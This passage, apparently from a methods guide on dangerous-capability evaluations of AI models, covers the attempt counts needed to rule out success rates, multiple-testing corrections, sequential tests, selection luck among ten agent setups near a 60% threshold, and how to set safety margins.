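| 0 | 59 | 55% |
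| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |
| 4 | 181 | 96% |

The evaluator has to choose the row before testing. Starting with 59 attempts and moving down a row after each success would give a dangerous model several chances to pass.

These numbers also depend on how the attempts are spread over tasks. Fifty-nine failures at one task rule out a 5% success rate on that task only. One failure at each of 59 randomly chosen tasks rules out an average success rate of 5% across such tasks, though the model might still solve 4% of them every time. Six attempts at each of ten tasks may provide much less evidence about the average than one attempt at each of 60 tasks. If the model always succeeds or always fails at any given task, repeated attempts add no information, and failing all ten tasks only lowers the upper limit on the average to 26%.

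Evaluators usually test for many capabilities at once, for which Bukkapatnam and Karuturi give the Bonferroni correction and a related one called Simes. With ten capabilities, Bonferroni raises the number of failures needed to rule out a 5% success rate from 59 to 104 for each. A developer needs the correction when claiming separately that each capability is absent, because each claim is another chance to be wrong. A single claim that the model has none of the ten doesn't need it. If the model does have one of them, the developer would make that claim only if the test for that capability missed it, which happens at most 5% of the time.

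### Stopping early without adding errors

An evaluator who checks the results after every attempt and stops when they look good will make more errors than planned. A sequential test avoids this by fixing the stopping rule in advance. The version that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use, the sequential probability ratio test, tracks how much better one hypothesis explains the results than another. To compare an acceptable success probability of 1% with an unacceptable 5%, allowing about a 5% chance of error each way, the evaluator proceeds as follows:

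1. Start a running total at zero.
2. After each failure, add $\ln(0.99/0.95)$, or 0.041.
3. After each success, subtract $\ln(0.05/0.01)$, or 1.61.
4. Clear the model if the total reaches $\ln(0.95/0.05)$, or 2.94, and flag it if the total falls to −2.94.

A model that never succeeds passes the test after 72 attempts, and each success adds 40 attempts to that number. Two successes in the first eight attempts flag the model. If the true success probability is 1%, the test takes about 110 attempts on average, compared with 181 for the fixed test with similar error rates. This reduction is close to the maximum of 40% that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report for models that lack the capability.

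A sequential test saves attempts on average, but it can take much longer when the model's success rate is between the two rates, so the plan needs a maximum number of attempts and a rule for what to do if the test reaches it without a decision. Treating an undecided test as a failure to clear the model keeps the miss rate under control. A sequential test also has to run its attempts in order or in small batches, which may take too long if each attempt lasts a day.

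### Ten agent setups and a threshold of 60%

Suppose an evaluator runs ten agent setups once on each of the same 100 tasks. The errors in the setups' scores have a correlation of 0.75. The best setup scores 62%, and the developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model that reaches 60%.

If the setups are equally good, the expected luck in the top score is about 3.8 points, as it was for ten equally good prompts with the same correlation. The luck is smaller if the setups truly differ. The evaluator can judge this from the spread of the ten scores, because luck alone would give them a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. Here are three possibilities with a typical lead for the winner:

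| Standard deviation of the ten scores | Average score | Luck in the top score | Corrected top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 points | 58.2% | 3.8 points | 58.2% |
| 3.5 points | 56.6% | 2.7 points | 59.3% |
| 5 points | 54.3% | 1.9 points | 60.1% |

The correction can put the model on either side of the threshold, and an estimate of the spread from ten scores is typically off by about a quarter. A larger problem is the error that all ten setups share because they were tested on the same 100 tasks. This shared error has a standard deviation of 4.3 points, and the correction doesn't remove it. In the first row, the 95% interval around 58.2% runs from about 50% to 67%.

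The evaluator therefore runs the winning setup on 100 new tasks, and the setup solves 57. Using new tasks removes the selection luck, but the 95% interval still runs from 47% to 66%. The evaluator could have ruled out a true score of 60% at 95% confidence only if the setup had solved 51 or fewer. If the true score is 58.2%, the evaluator would need about 4,600 tasks to have an 80% chance of showing that it is below 60%.

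An attacker who can tell when an attack has worked could try all ten setups on every target instead of choosing one. If the setups are equally good and success probabilities across tasks follow a Beta distribution with the same average and correlation, at least one of the ten would succeed on about 74% of tasks. The evaluator can check this by counting the tasks that at least one setup solved. The difference between 58% and 74% is four times as large as the selection luck, so the developer needs to decide whether the threshold refers to one setup or all ten together before debating the correction.

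For an attacker limited to one setup, the report should give 62% as the best score among ten setups and 57%, with its interval, as that setup's score on new tasks. The test has neither shown that the model reaches 60% nor ruled it out. A developer who promised safeguards at 60% should apply them or find much stronger evidence that the model is below 60%.

### Should luck serve as the safety margin?

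Some would compare the 62% with the threshold without correcting for sampling luck. They can argue that tests of dangerous capabilities tend to underestimate them, so an error in the other direction is welcome. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a success proves a capability exists but sets only a lower bound, and that nobody knows how far above that bound protective measures have to reach. *Safety Cases* (2024), on how developers could justify releasing advanced models, considers evidence of inability conservative only with a large margin of safety, since later software could make a harmless model dangerous.

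Those are good arguments for a margin, but selection luck is a strange way to supply one, because its size depends on the number of setups and tasks, not on how much attackers' methods may improve. With 2,500 tasks instead of 100, the expected luck in the worked example would fall from 3.8 points to 0.8, but attackers' prompts could still improve just as much. The Frontier Model Forum instead describes adding explicit room for better techniques and letting results expire after a limited time. When a high score means safety, selection luck reduces the margin, because picking the best of ten safety configurations makes a model look safer than it is.

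A calculation can test both positions. Suppose the evaluator has the same ten setups and 100 tasks, and considers four rules for clearing a model:

| The evaluator clears the model if... | Miss: all ten setups truly at 60% | Miss: one setup at 60%, the others far worse | Correctly clears: all ten at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| the best of ten scores below 60% | 17% | 46% | 89% |
| the best of ten scores 56% or lower | 5% | 24% | 72% |
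| the best of ten scores 51% or lower | Under 1% | 4% | 30% |
| the winner scores 51% or lower on 100 new tasks | 4% | 4% | 62% |

The first rule has no margin except luck. It works moderately well when all ten setups are equally good, but when only one is good, luck hardly raises the score and the rule misses the model almost half the time. The second rule has the right cut-off for equally good setups but fails in the same way when they differ. Testing on new tasks gives a low miss rate in both cases and clears twice as many harmless models as the third rule.

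So when new tasks are available, it is better to report an unbiased score and state the margin separately. The margin has to cover sampling error plus whatever the developer allows for better elicitation after release. The drawback is that many models somewhat below the threshold won't pass. UK AISI similarly argues that confidence that a model lacks a capability should fall as its scores approach a threshold, even if they stay below it.

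### When no tasks can be held out

The third rule is attractive when every available task has been used to choose the setup. Its low miss rate doesn't depend on estimating the correlation or how much the setups differ. Suppose at least one setup has a true score of 60% or more. However many setups are tested, the best measured score can be 51% or lower only if that setup also scored 51% or lower, which happens at most 4% of the time. Leaving the upward bias in is safer here, because subtracting it would require knowing whether the setups are equally good, and a wrong guess could lead to clearing a dangerous model. The ordinary margin for sampling error is still needed in addition to this bias.

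The rule is strict when there are very few tasks. With 20 tasks and a 60% threshold, the evaluator can clear a model only if its best setup solves at most seven. With ten equally good setups and a correlation of 0.75, the evaluator would clear a model with a true success rate of 20% about 90% of the time, but one with a true rate of 35% only about 30% of the time. The developer would often have to add safeguards that a larger test would have shown were unnecessary.

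Rerunning the same 20 tasks can recover some of that loss, because fresh attempts remove the luck of the original ones. A rerun can't show whether the winner merely suits those tasks, so the evaluator should report the result as applying only to them. The evaluator should also check the winner's prompt and transcripts for signs of such a fit, such as a hint that helps with several of the tasks.
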